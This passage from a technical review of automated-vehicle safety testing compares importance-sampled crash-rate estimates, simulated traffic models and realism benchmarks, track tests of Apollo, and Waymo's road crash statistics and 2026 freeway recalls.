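The Michigan group has since changed the method. Liu and colleagues released a first version of the follow-up in May 2025 and a two-part version in October 2026.

Recorded driving contains too few crashes to model how people cause them, so Liu and colleagues give each simulated driver a small chance of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics. The simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because the team tuned the errors to crash statistics, the close match mainly shows that the tuning worked.

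The 2026 description of the method also replaces the trained network with a fixed formula from the group's 2021 work, so its results are not further evidence for dense reinforcement learning.

Autoware's estimated rate of about 3 crashes per thousand miles is roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A car that crashes this often is a poor test of how much time importance sampling saves. It would crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles of unaltered traffic, enough to estimate its crash rate with 30% precision at the 90% confidence level that Feng and colleagues used. The method matters more for a car as safe as a human driver, which would need about 10 million miles to crash 30 times.

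Feng and colleagues wrote that results from their simulated ordinary traffic could represent a car's real-world safety. Liu and colleagues are more cautious. They gave Autoware the true positions of the other vehicles, and they acknowledge that simulating realistic human driving over long periods is still a significant challenge.

Other researchers object to how simulations generate dangerous situations. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how the simulated people behave, how their vehicles move and how often each situation occurs. It proposes CrashSim, a system that looks up real crashes similar to the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) also starts from real crashes. According to the paper,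 a standard traffic predictor produces few dangerous cases because it keeps only the six most likely patterns of movement.

Basing scenarios on real crashes should make them more believable, but estimating a failure rate also requires weighting each scenario by how often it occurs. Crash records alone can't provide these weights, because they leave out similar situations that ended safely.

### Missing failures and unstable weights

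Importance sampling is correct on average only if the altered traffic can produce every crash that ordinary traffic can. The model of ordinary traffic must also include the behaviour that leads to crashes. If no simulated driver ever reverses out of a driveway, the estimate includes no crashes with reversing cars, however many runs the testers make. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road but left out factors such as weather. They suggest collecting more data to fill such gaps, but this helps only with dangers that someone has thought of.

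Training can also hide failures. A network trained only on the traffic it currently generates learns nothing about manoeuvres missing from that traffic. It can also improve its score by avoiding crashes that are difficult to evaluate. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, crashes became more frequent during training, yet the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. To correct this, they collected training data with a fixed rule that makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time and follows ordinary driving otherwise.

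The formula that identifies dangerous manoeuvres is another source of error. It uses a model of a human driver in place of the automated car, because testers can't see how the car makes decisions, but an automated car may fail where a person would not. Autoware, for instance, stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

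Liu and colleagues guard against this by mixing ordinary behaviour with the dangerous manoeuvres, so that the traffic can still produce situations that the human model rates as harmless. Their printed formula is probably a misprint, because it omits the ordinary behaviour and its probabilities add up to 3,000 instead of 1.

Mixing keeps these failures possible, but they can make the estimate unstable. In the cut-in example, nine out of ten runs are ordinary encounters, and a failure in an ordinary run is weighted by 1.11. Suppose the car also fails in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary encounters, which brings the true rate to 15 per million. The 9,000 ordinary runs have a 91% chance of containing no such failure, in which case the estimate is about 5 per million. If they contain one, the estimate rises to about 116 per million. Over many repetitions, the estimates would average to the true rate,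 but a single estimate would almost certainly be far off.

Long runs make this worse because each weight is a product of many ratios. If testers altered the behaviour of eight vehicles 10 times a second for 10 seconds, each weight would be a product of 800 ratios. A 1% difference in every ratio, all in the same direction, would change the weight by a factor of nearly 2,900. Feng and colleagues reduce the problem by altering only one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments.

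### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A search that is rewarded for any collision tends to find useless ones. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran the standard method on two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. In all 25 failures it found, a pedestrian moved into a car that had already stopped.

Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. The first adds a bonus for failures unlike those already found. With it, the search returned 15 failures caused by pedestrians, 4 in which the leading car braked too little and 6 in which the second car followed too closely. The second change counts a collision only if the car broke the rules of the RSS contract. In a test with one pedestrian, the standard method mostly found collisions for which the car was not to blame, while the version with RSS found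 only collisions in which the car had responded improperly at some point. They left combining the two changes to future work.

Discarding unavoidable crashes makes sense when the aim is to find faults, but the resulting rate covers only avoidable crashes. Suppose that no driver could have avoided 40 of the 50 failures in the cut-in example. The car then has 1 avoidable failure per million encounters and 5 in total. Human crash rates include unavoidable crashes, so only the total is comparable with them. A maker that compared its avoidable crashes with the human total would make its car look five times safer than it is. Including extreme manoeuvres does not bias the total if each crash is weighted correctly, but it wastes runs on crashes that barely affect the estimate.

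Liu and colleagues treat the two aims separately. Their scenario tests exclude cases they class as infeasible. For cut-ins, these are cases that would require harder braking than any human driver used in the recorded data. An automated car that brakes harder than those drivers might avoid some of the excluded crashes.

Their crash rate, by contrast, includes crashes in which Autoware had the right of way. At roundabouts, it repeatedly collided with cars that merged without yielding, because it reacted only once they were in its path. By then it may have been too late to stop, but a driver who saw that the other car was not going to yield and slowed down would probably have avoided the crash. Whether a crash counts as avoidable therefore depends on how far back the testers look. A car that stays out of other drivers' blind spots may never face some of these emergencies, but a test that starts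 with the emergency does not measure that benefit.

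## How the choice of simulated traffic changes the verdict

Whether a simulated crash happens depends on the other drivers as well as the car under test. If the car pulls out in front of a lorry, they collide if the lorry carries on but not if it brakes. Whoever sets up the simulation has to choose how the lorry drives, and two studies from May and June 2026 measured how much that choice matters.

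### Replay and the Intelligent Driver Model

In log replay, each simulated road user repeats the movements that sensors recorded on a real drive. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactSim-Bench* that no simulation could be closer to real driving if the ego vehicle also repeats its recorded drive exactly. If it does anything else, replay becomes less realistic because the other road users can't react. For example, if a software update makes the ego vehicle brake earlier for an amber light, the replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed and runs into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Replay can also hide a fault. If the recorded driver slowed to let the original car merge, the replayed car slows at the same moment, however badly the new software merges.

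The usual alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car in front that Martin Treiber and colleagues published in 2000. It gives a car's acceleration at each moment:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\Big(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\Big), \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed its driver would like, and $s$ the gap to the car in front. The driver wants a gap of $s^*$, made up of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance the car covers in $T$ seconds, and an extra margin if it is closing on the car in front at speed $\Delta v$. The other constants are the maximum acceleration $a$, a comfortable braking rate $b$, and $\delta$, which controls how the acceleration falls as the car nears $v_0$. On an empty road the last term in the brackets vanishes, and the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$. In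 traffic that term grows as the gap shrinks, and the car brakes.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) uses $v_0 = 15$ m/s, $s_0 = 1$ m, $T = 1.5$ s, $a = 1$ m/s², $b = 2$ m/s² and $\delta = 4$. With these values, a car following another at 10 m/s settles at a gap of about 18 metres. If a third car cuts in 10 metres ahead at the same speed, the follower brakes at about 1.8 m/s².

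These simulated cars follow rules that keep them in the centre of their lanes and make them respond only to what is in front of them. They never edge out at a junction or misjudge a gap. In their survey of traffic modelling, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) find that such rules capture the overall patterns of traffic but not the variety of individual drivers.

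### Traffic that learns to drive

Imitation learning starts from recordings. In its simplest form, a developer collects $N$ pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that a human driver took in it, then adjusts a neural network $\pi_\theta$ to make its average error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

SMART, a widely used model of this kind, divides driving into half-second movements and predicts the next one for every road user, much as a language model predicts the next word. Small errors build up because a car that drifts slightly off course is in a situation unlike those in the recordings, so the model's next prediction is likely to be worse. A later method, CAT-K, trains the model to recover from its own mistakes by letting it drive during training and choosing whichever of its most likely next movements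 is closest to the recording.

Rule-based traffic has an advantage in long simulations. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, ran the rule-based simulator SUMO for 60 seconds at a time and found it steadier than the learned models, although it has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters compared with their millions.

Self-play needs no recordings of how people respond. One network controls every car in the scene and learns by trial and error from rewards. Distelzweig and colleagues trained two versions, and in the simpler one the rewards depend only on reaching a destination, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* argues that traffic agents need to be reliable above all, because a car that crashes by accident makes the test results harder to interpret. But a network trained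 only with copies of itself can settle on conventions that nobody else follows, like the warehouse robots that all gave way to the left.

### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

The robotaxi company Waymo runs the best-known test of realism, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the official page of the contest, entrants receive a map and one second of recorded traffic, and simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Only one of the possible futures actually happened, so the score measures how probable the simulations make that one. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write it as

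$$\text{realism} = \sum_{d} w_d \left[\prod_{(a,t)\in V} \hat{P}_{d,a}\big(k^*_{d,a,t}\big)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

Each $d$ is a feature of driving, such as speed, with its range divided into 20 bands. For road user $a$ at time $t$, $k^*$ is the band that contains the recorded value, and $\hat{P}$ is the share of simulated values in that band. If a quarter of a car's simulated speeds fall in the same band as its recorded speed, that moment scores 0.25. The formula takes the geometric mean of these scores over the set $V$ of road users and moments, then combines the features' means using weights $w_d$.

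*Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights as 25% each for collisions and leaving the road, and a combined 20% for four measures of speed and acceleration. The remaining 30% covers distances, time to collision and red lights.

Pei and colleagues' model, SMART-R1, led the 2025 leaderboard with a score of 0.7858 when they submitted it. Ahmadi and colleagues' model scores 0.7867, but their comparison gives every model a perfect score on the red-light feature. SMART-R1 scored 0.98 on that feature. A similar score would lower Ahmadi and colleagues' total to about 0.786, so the two models are practically level.

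For comparison, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, report scores of 0.3985 for cars that hold their speed and direction, and 0.8330 for the real recording entered as if it were a simulation. The leaders' scores are therefore almost nine-tenths of the way from the lower figure to the higher one. SUMO scored 0.653, but Waymo adjusts the formula every year, so scores from different versions are only roughly comparable. Waymo held no formal contest in 2026, according to Waymo's *Challenges*, but it still accepts entries to the leaderboard.

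Both leading teams trained their models on the realism score, which makes a high score less convincing. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy, and that progress may have levelled off partly because the score is flawed. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) describes one such flaw in a related score for longer simulations, where scenes that no new car ever entered scored highest.

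Realism is also different from competence. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model that imitates drivers scored 0.755 for realism, while self-play agents scored 0.68, or 0.725 with some human data added. Yet the imitation model crashed more and completed fewer of its journeys.

For verification, the contest's main weakness is how it treats the ego vehicle. Entrants have to simulate it too, and Waymo judges it by how well it imitates the recording. Waymo requires separate models for the ego vehicle and the traffic, so that the traffic could in principle work with new driving software. But in the contest the ego vehicle drives much as the recorded car did. A high score therefore shows that the traffic behaves normally around a car that drives this way, but it is little evidence of how the traffic would behave around one that drives differently.

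### When the ego vehicle leaves the recording

Zhang and colleagues built ReactSim-Bench to test this directly. They took recorded scenes from nuPlan, a public driving dataset, and gave the ego vehicle a different path from the one it had driven. They generated these paths by running a planner without navigation instructions 16 times on each scene. They discarded paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road, exceeded the limits of vehicle motion or barely affected other road users. People then checked the rest.

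This left 2,636 eight-second scenarios. The ego vehicle roughly follows its recorded path at a different speed in 937 of them, shifts sideways, for instance by changing lane, in 900, and heads in another direction in 799.

When the other road users replayed their recorded movements, at least one collided with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of the scenarios. The team chose paths that would cause conflicts, so this isn't the error rate of replay in general, but it shows how badly replay can fail once the ego vehicle does something new in busy traffic.

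They then let six learned models control the traffic. The table counts only collisions in which the other vehicle was at fault, so it excludes cases where the ego vehicle hit the other from behind. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the same model also drove the ego vehicle, as in Waymo's contest.

| Traffic | Collisions per 100 scenarios, ego vehicle on new path | Collisions per 100 scenarios, model drives everyone | Average distance from recording, model drives everyone |
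|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 98.3 | – | – |
| CTG | 62.0 | 25.3 | 1.94 m |
| VBD | 22.8 | 8.2 | 1.16 m |
| MTR | 14.6 | 7.8 | 2.55 m |
| CAT-K | 14.3 | 1.0 | 0.80 m |
| SMART | 14.2 | 1.3 | 0.80 m |
| TrajTok | 14.1 | 1.0 | 0.83 m |

The learned models do react, and the best of them caused about 86% fewer collisions than replay. But TrajTok still hit the ego vehicle about 14 times as often as when it controlled every car. One merging scene suggests why. The ego vehicle joined the main road earlier than in the recording, so the car behind needed to make room. CTG kept that car close to its recorded path and hit the ego vehicle. CAT-K slowed the car, but not enough, and TrajTok slowed it in time.

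Zhang and colleagues conclude that more realistic models do not necessarily react better. Their comparison of MTR and CTG supports this well, since MTR strayed further from the recordings but caused less than a quarter as many collisions. Their other example is weaker because, although CAT-K was slightly more realistic than SMART and reacted slightly worse, the difference in reaction was about two collisions in 2,636 scenarios. The three models closest to the recordings also had the fewest collisions, so realism may still help.

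Simulated cars can also drive implausibly even when the collision count is low. MTR's cars turned more sharply than the benchmark's limit in 14% of time steps, compared with 2.5% in the recordings. SMART's cars accelerated or braked at more than 6 m/s² in almost 10% of time steps, and real drivers normally brake that hard only in an emergency. If the surrounding cars avoid collisions with moves like these, the ego vehicle may look safer in a test than it is.

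The traffic's reactions also depend on how often it replans, because a model can plan several steps ahead and carry them out before taking in new information. At 10 m/s, a car that replans once a second can travel up to 10 metres before it responds to a change, compared with 5 metres if it replans twice a second. In ReactSim-Bench, replanning more than once a second generally improved reactions, though not for every model, because frequent replanning also lets errors accumulate. Waymo's contest gives developers an incentive to replan less often, since earlier research found better realism when models replanned less than once every two seconds, and the rules have to forbid such long intervals. A developer who tunes traffic for realism alone could therefore make it slower to react.

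ReactSim-Bench uses a form of replay for the ego vehicle, which follows its new path whatever the traffic does. Real driving software would often brake too. The collision counts therefore measure how well the traffic agents avoid an ego vehicle that does not react to them, and do not predict how often a reacting ego vehicle would crash.

### Five planners in eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues let the ego vehicle react too. In BehaviorBench, they ran five planners, the programs that choose the ego vehicle's path, against eight kinds of traffic. They used two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo recordings. One set contains the most interactive scenes they could find, with crossing paths, close encounters and dense traffic, and the other is a random sample.

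Two of the planners are rule-based. One follows the IDM formula, and the other, PDM, tries 15 variations of it with different target speeds and picks the best, assuming that everyone else holds a constant speed. PDM won a planning contest in 2023, but it can't change lanes. The remaining planners are the imitation model SMART, a self-play network, and a hybrid that switches from PDM to the self-play network when PDM finds no acceptable path.

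Each run earns a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{collision})(1-\text{off-road})(\text{goal})\,\big(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centring}}\big)$$

The first three terms are each 0 or 1, so a run scores 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Successful runs score higher for smooth driving, pointing along the lane and staying near its centre. The published scores are averages multiplied by 100. The table gives the scores on the interactive set in four of the eight kinds of traffic and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the planner caused a collision.

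| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 20.52 (1.5%) | 15.05 (1.7%) | 15.70 (1.5%) | 12.13 (3.6%) |
| PDM | 29.06 (0.9%) | 23.99 (1.7%) | 30.43 (1.0%) | 20.60 (3.1%) |
| SMART | 33.29 (3.5%) | 27.72 (14.3%) | 36.20 (4.3%) | 37.65 (8.7%) |
| Self-play | 59.53 (0.5%) | 46.69 (4.0%) | 48.50 (4.6%) | 38.81 (21.2%) |
| Hybrid | 59.37 (0.9%) | 48.49 (0.5%) | 54.09 (2.9%) | 41.66 (14.6%) |

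The self-play planner caused 5 collisions in 1,000 scenes when driving among copies of itself, 40 in rule-based traffic and 212 in replayed traffic. The software and the starting scenes were the same in all three tests.

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play planners overfit to their training partners, meaning that they learn habits that work only with those partners. The self-play planner's score fell by 22%, from 59.53 in self-play traffic to 46.69 in IDM traffic. This drop is not good evidence of overfitting, because all five planners' scores fell by between 17% and 27%, which suggests that self-play traffic is easier for all of them.

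The collision rates are better evidence. The self-play planner's rate rose eightfold in IDM traffic, while the two rule-based planners' rates rose much less. But SMART's rate rose fourfold even though it had never trained with self-play cars, so part of the self-play planner's increase probably comes from the IDM traffic itself. In tests at intervals during training, the self-play planner's collision rate stayed near zero among copies of itself. In IDM traffic it remained about ten times as high and did not steadily improve, so more of the same training probably would not have solved the problem.

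The 212 collisions include some caused by the planner and some caused by replay. A replayed car keeps going even if the ego vehicle is now in its way, and the crash can still count as the ego vehicle's fault under the scoring rules. Replay may also favour planners that drive like the person in the recording. SMART, which imitates recorded drivers, is the only planner that scored higher in replayed traffic than in any other kind.

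On the random set, PDM outscored the self-play planner in all eight kinds of traffic, including by 63.67 to 58.77 in rule-based traffic, so their ranking reversed because of the change of scenes rather than the choice of traffic. The ranking also depended on the scoring formula. PDM reached its goal in only 68% of these scenes, compared with 92% for the self-play planner, and the two caused collisions at about the same rate, so a tester who cared mainly about clearing junctions would have preferred the self-play planner. PDM scored higher because its successful drives were much smoother and better aligned with the lane.

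These numbers are not crash rates for real roads, because the simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs, every planner knows exactly where the other vehicles are, and cars disappear when they reach their destinations. The team also measured the realism of its traffic with an earlier version of Waymo's score. On the interactive set, SMART scored 0.74 and IDM 0.67. The self-play traffic, in which the self-play planner did best, scored lowest of all at 0.64.

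### What a simulation result applies to

A simulation result applies to a vehicle only with the other road users, scenes and measure used in the test. For example, the self-play planner causes a collision in 0.5% of interactive scenes when it drives among copies of itself. A manufacturer that published only the 0.5% figure would mislead a regulator, even though the figure is accurate. The weighted crash rates in the previous section also depend on their traffic models.

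A contract such as RSS states its assumptions about other drivers explicitly. In a simulation, those assumptions are built into the traffic software, so a useful test report has to give the traffic model, its version and settings, and how often it replans. The report should also distinguish traffic meant to be ordinary from test agents built to provoke a crash.

Testing against several kinds of traffic is a good way to find weaknesses. If a planner does well in one kind and badly in another, an engineer can investigate why. Averaging the results doesn't produce a real-world rate, because nobody has shown what mixture of rule-followers, imitators and self-play cars would match the drivers in a given city. Good results in all eight kinds would be reassuring, but every kind could still fail to expose the same weakness.

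### Giving traffic a driving style

Real traffic contains both timid and pushy drivers, and researchers have tried to reproduce the range. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a single self-play network that takes its reward weights as an input, so changing the weights changes how it drives. Their "aggressive" car has a collision penalty of 0.2 and no penalty for harsh braking, while their "cautious" one has a collision penalty of 3 and the highest penalty for discomfort.

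The labels "aggressive" and "cautious" were a poor guide to how hard a test would be. On the interactive set, the self-play planner scored 58.44 in aggressive traffic, almost as much as among its own copies, but only 44.34 in cautious traffic, where slow cars blocked its way. The score in aggressive traffic is some evidence that the planner can cope with cars other than its training partners, although the aggressive cars had also learned by self-play in the same simulator and may drive similarly. When cars with these driving styles were tested as the ego vehicle, the cautious one crashed slightly more often than the normal one, perhaps because hesitating in dense traffic creates conflicts.

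Some cars also behaved in ways that their driving style doesn't explain. One aggressive car drove in the wrong lane, and a normal one failed to complete a left turn. The team regards such behaviour as a useful stress test, which is reasonable for finding faults but not for estimating a failure rate.

Lu and colleagues added controls for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration to an imitation model. The speed and acceleration controls worked best, and the safety control had a smaller effect. The control for staying on the road improved one measure of road-keeping but did not reduce driving off the road.

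In an early version, the speed control was supposed to produce slower drivers, but it got excellent results by making 76% of the cars stand still. The final version kept 95% of recorded speed. Its realism score of 0.7145 is well below the leaders', so for now testers have to give up some realism to get this control.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Models of pedestrians and cyclists are less developed than models of drivers. The IDM formula describes a car following another car, and has no equivalent for someone deciding whether to cross the road. Waymo's contest includes pedestrians and cyclists, but its time-to-collision feature covers only vehicles. The contest also leaves out anyone who enters the scene after the simulation starts, such as a cyclist who appears from behind a truck.

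In ReactSim-Bench, the count of collisions with the ego vehicle includes only other vehicles, so a model could make pedestrians walk into the side of the ego vehicle without increasing the count.

BehaviorBench replays all its pedestrians and cyclists from recordings, even when the cars around them react, and counts any collision with one as the ego vehicle's fault. A planner that reaches a crossing two seconds later than the recorded car did may be held at fault for hitting a pedestrian who walks straight into its path. Another planner may get through safely because the recorded pedestrian happened to wait.

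In the left turn from the first section, the pedestrian started to cross because the oncoming car had slowed down. In BehaviorBench's IDM traffic, that car could slow down, but the pedestrian would still cross or wait exactly as in the recording.

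## Track tests and road records as checks on the models

When a planner hits a simulated pedestrian, the fault may lie in the planner, the simulated traffic or the simulator itself. An engineer can narrow down the cause by rerunning the simulation, then staging the scenario with a real car on a test track, and finally looking at what happens on public roads. Each step is more realistic than the last but gives the engineer less control.

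### The same simulation a thousand times

Many driving simulators, including CARLA, run on game engines. Game developers care more about speed than exact repetition, because players don't mind if the same move ends slightly differently next time. But testers need repeatable results, because if a car hits a pedestrian in one run and misses in the next with nothing changed, they can't tell whether a software fix has worked.

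Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how much CARLA's results vary. They set up six short scenes at a T-junction, gave every car and pedestrian a fixed list of points to follow, and ran each scene 1,000 times. They logged each road user's position every tenth of a second and calculated its standard deviation at each moment. They set a tolerance of 1 cm, since an error of a metre could turn a near miss into a collision. The table gives the largest standard deviation in each scene.

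| Scene | All data | Computer at most 75% busy, data before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, no collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians collide | Practically zero | Practically zero |

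Heavy load on the computer caused some of the variation. When the team ran other programs alongside CARLA and the load rose above about 75%, even the cars that never collided strayed outside the tolerance. This was probably because a busy computer processes the simulator's tasks in a different order each time. Giving CARLA priority over the other programs reduced the variation but did not remove it.

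The other cause was collisions involving cars, which made a car's position unpredictable as soon as it hit something. In the scene with the pedestrian, the position of the second car also began to vary about five seconds later, although that car had hit nothing. Chance and colleagues therefore advise testers to end a run at the first collision and keep the load at or below 75%. Testers who follow this advice can trust the first impact but can't use the simulator to study a pile-up.

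These limits apply to one computer and one version of CARLA, so the paper also describes how to find them on another system. The tester fixes the time step, the random seeds and the software versions, then repeats each scene under increasing load and notes where the variation exceeds the tolerance.

The choice of statistic is a weakness. In a preliminary trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, and three were off by more than about 10 cm. To avoid hiding such rare errors, the team reported the standard deviation across runs at its worst moment instead of averaging it over time. But a standard deviation is itself a kind of average over runs. Three runs that were each 10 cm off would give a standard deviation of about 0.5 cm, which is within the tolerance. The largest difference between any two runs would be a safer measure.

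None of the cars in this experiment ran driving software. Software that reacts to its surroundings may turn a small difference in position into a large one. Repeatable results can also be unrealistic, because a simulator can produce the same error in every run.

### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked simulated results against a real car. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. The safety property was

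$$\Box\,(\text{distance} > 2.5\text{ m}),$$

where the distance is between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead at the limit would be almost touching it.

The team built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario in it. About 2% violated the property. They then chose seven versions to repeat at the real site, using a Lincoln MKZ that ran the open-source driving software Apollo and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. About eight people took half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day to do around 25 runs.

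| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation and track results agreed in 19 of 23 runs. Of the runs classed as unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the runs classed as safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track.

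If the simulated verdicts were unrelated to the track results, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming independent runs. The simulation was therefore useful for choosing tests. The percentages are much less certain. With 5 unsafe runs out of 8, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

The 93.3% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because when a simulator passes nearly everything, even a small error rate among the passes can account for most of the failures it should have found. About 26 of the simulated versions were unsafe and 1,268 were safe. If 1 in 15 of the safe ones failed on the track, there would be about 85 failures, compared with 16 from the unsafe ones. The real number of failures among the safe versions is probably far lower, because the team deliberately took most of its safe runs from cases close to failure.

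### Where the track and the simulator disagreed

Repeating a single version on the track could give very different results. For one version, the smallest distance was 4.78 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. In the near miss from the "safe" group, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

Some of this came from the equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically, so someone watched a countdown and started it by hand. The car's starting position depended on GPS, the simulated laser sensor returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation.

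To remove the timing errors, Fremont and colleagues took the dummy's actual movements from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch in space and time together. Two paths that differ by 1 metre at a single point, or by 1 second throughout, are 1 unit apart. The simulated paths were on average 5 to 11 units from the real ones. The five supposedly identical simulations also differed from one another by 1 to 4 units. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

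A limit on this distance would let an engineer apply a guarantee from simulation to the road. If the real car is never more than half a metre from the simulated one, a simulated clearance of 3 metres means at least 2.5 metres in reality. But the streets at the test site are only about 6 metres wide, so a margin of 5 metres or more would rule out almost every turn. The team concluded that their simulation was not accurate enough to support such guarantees.

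They also replayed the car's logs to find out why it had failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A proof about the car's decisions could have helped with the switching, but not with the undetected pedestrian.

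The Apollo version tested dated from January 2019, so these failures are weak evidence about current vehicles. The track's practical limits matter more, because twenty-five runs a day are enough to check a sample of simulated results but far too few to estimate how often a good car crashes.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Public roads supply far more miles than test tracks, and Waymo has published the largest record. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%.

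Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that US law requires it to file. The human figure comes from police crash records and mileage estimates, and takes several steps to build:

1. Count the passenger vehicles involved in crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
2. Divide by the miles that such vehicles drove there.
3. Give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.
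4. Raise the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that national research suggests nobody reports to the police.

Without the last step, the correction for under-reporting, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. The size of the correction is uncertain, since under-reporting may differ from city to city. But the advantage does not depend on it, because Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag goes off, and the reduction there is also 82%.

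Human drivers also include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo argues that they belong in a comparison meant to measure its effect on today's roads. But that comparison doesn't show that the cars match a careful, sober driver, which is closer to the standard in the British draft principles.

### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By this standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

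The injury result is close to Waymo's own, which is good evidence that the company has not simply chosen a flattering method. The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both figures can be right because they cover different years and types of crash. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

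The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did not run driverless trips on freeways in those years, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Its cars also often drive empty, so a crash exposes fewer people to injury. On the second point, Waymo replies that its airbags go off even when the car is empty, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

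IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. The researchers had to discard hundreds of duplicate reports and judge the rest by hand, which would not be practical for much larger fleets.

### Driving into closed lanes

A car can break an important rule many times without adding to its crash rate. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports 13 incidents in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted freeway driving in May and recalled the software in June. A letter from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), lists 3,871 affected vehicles.

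Closed-lane incidents recurred in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to drive around police cars holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11.

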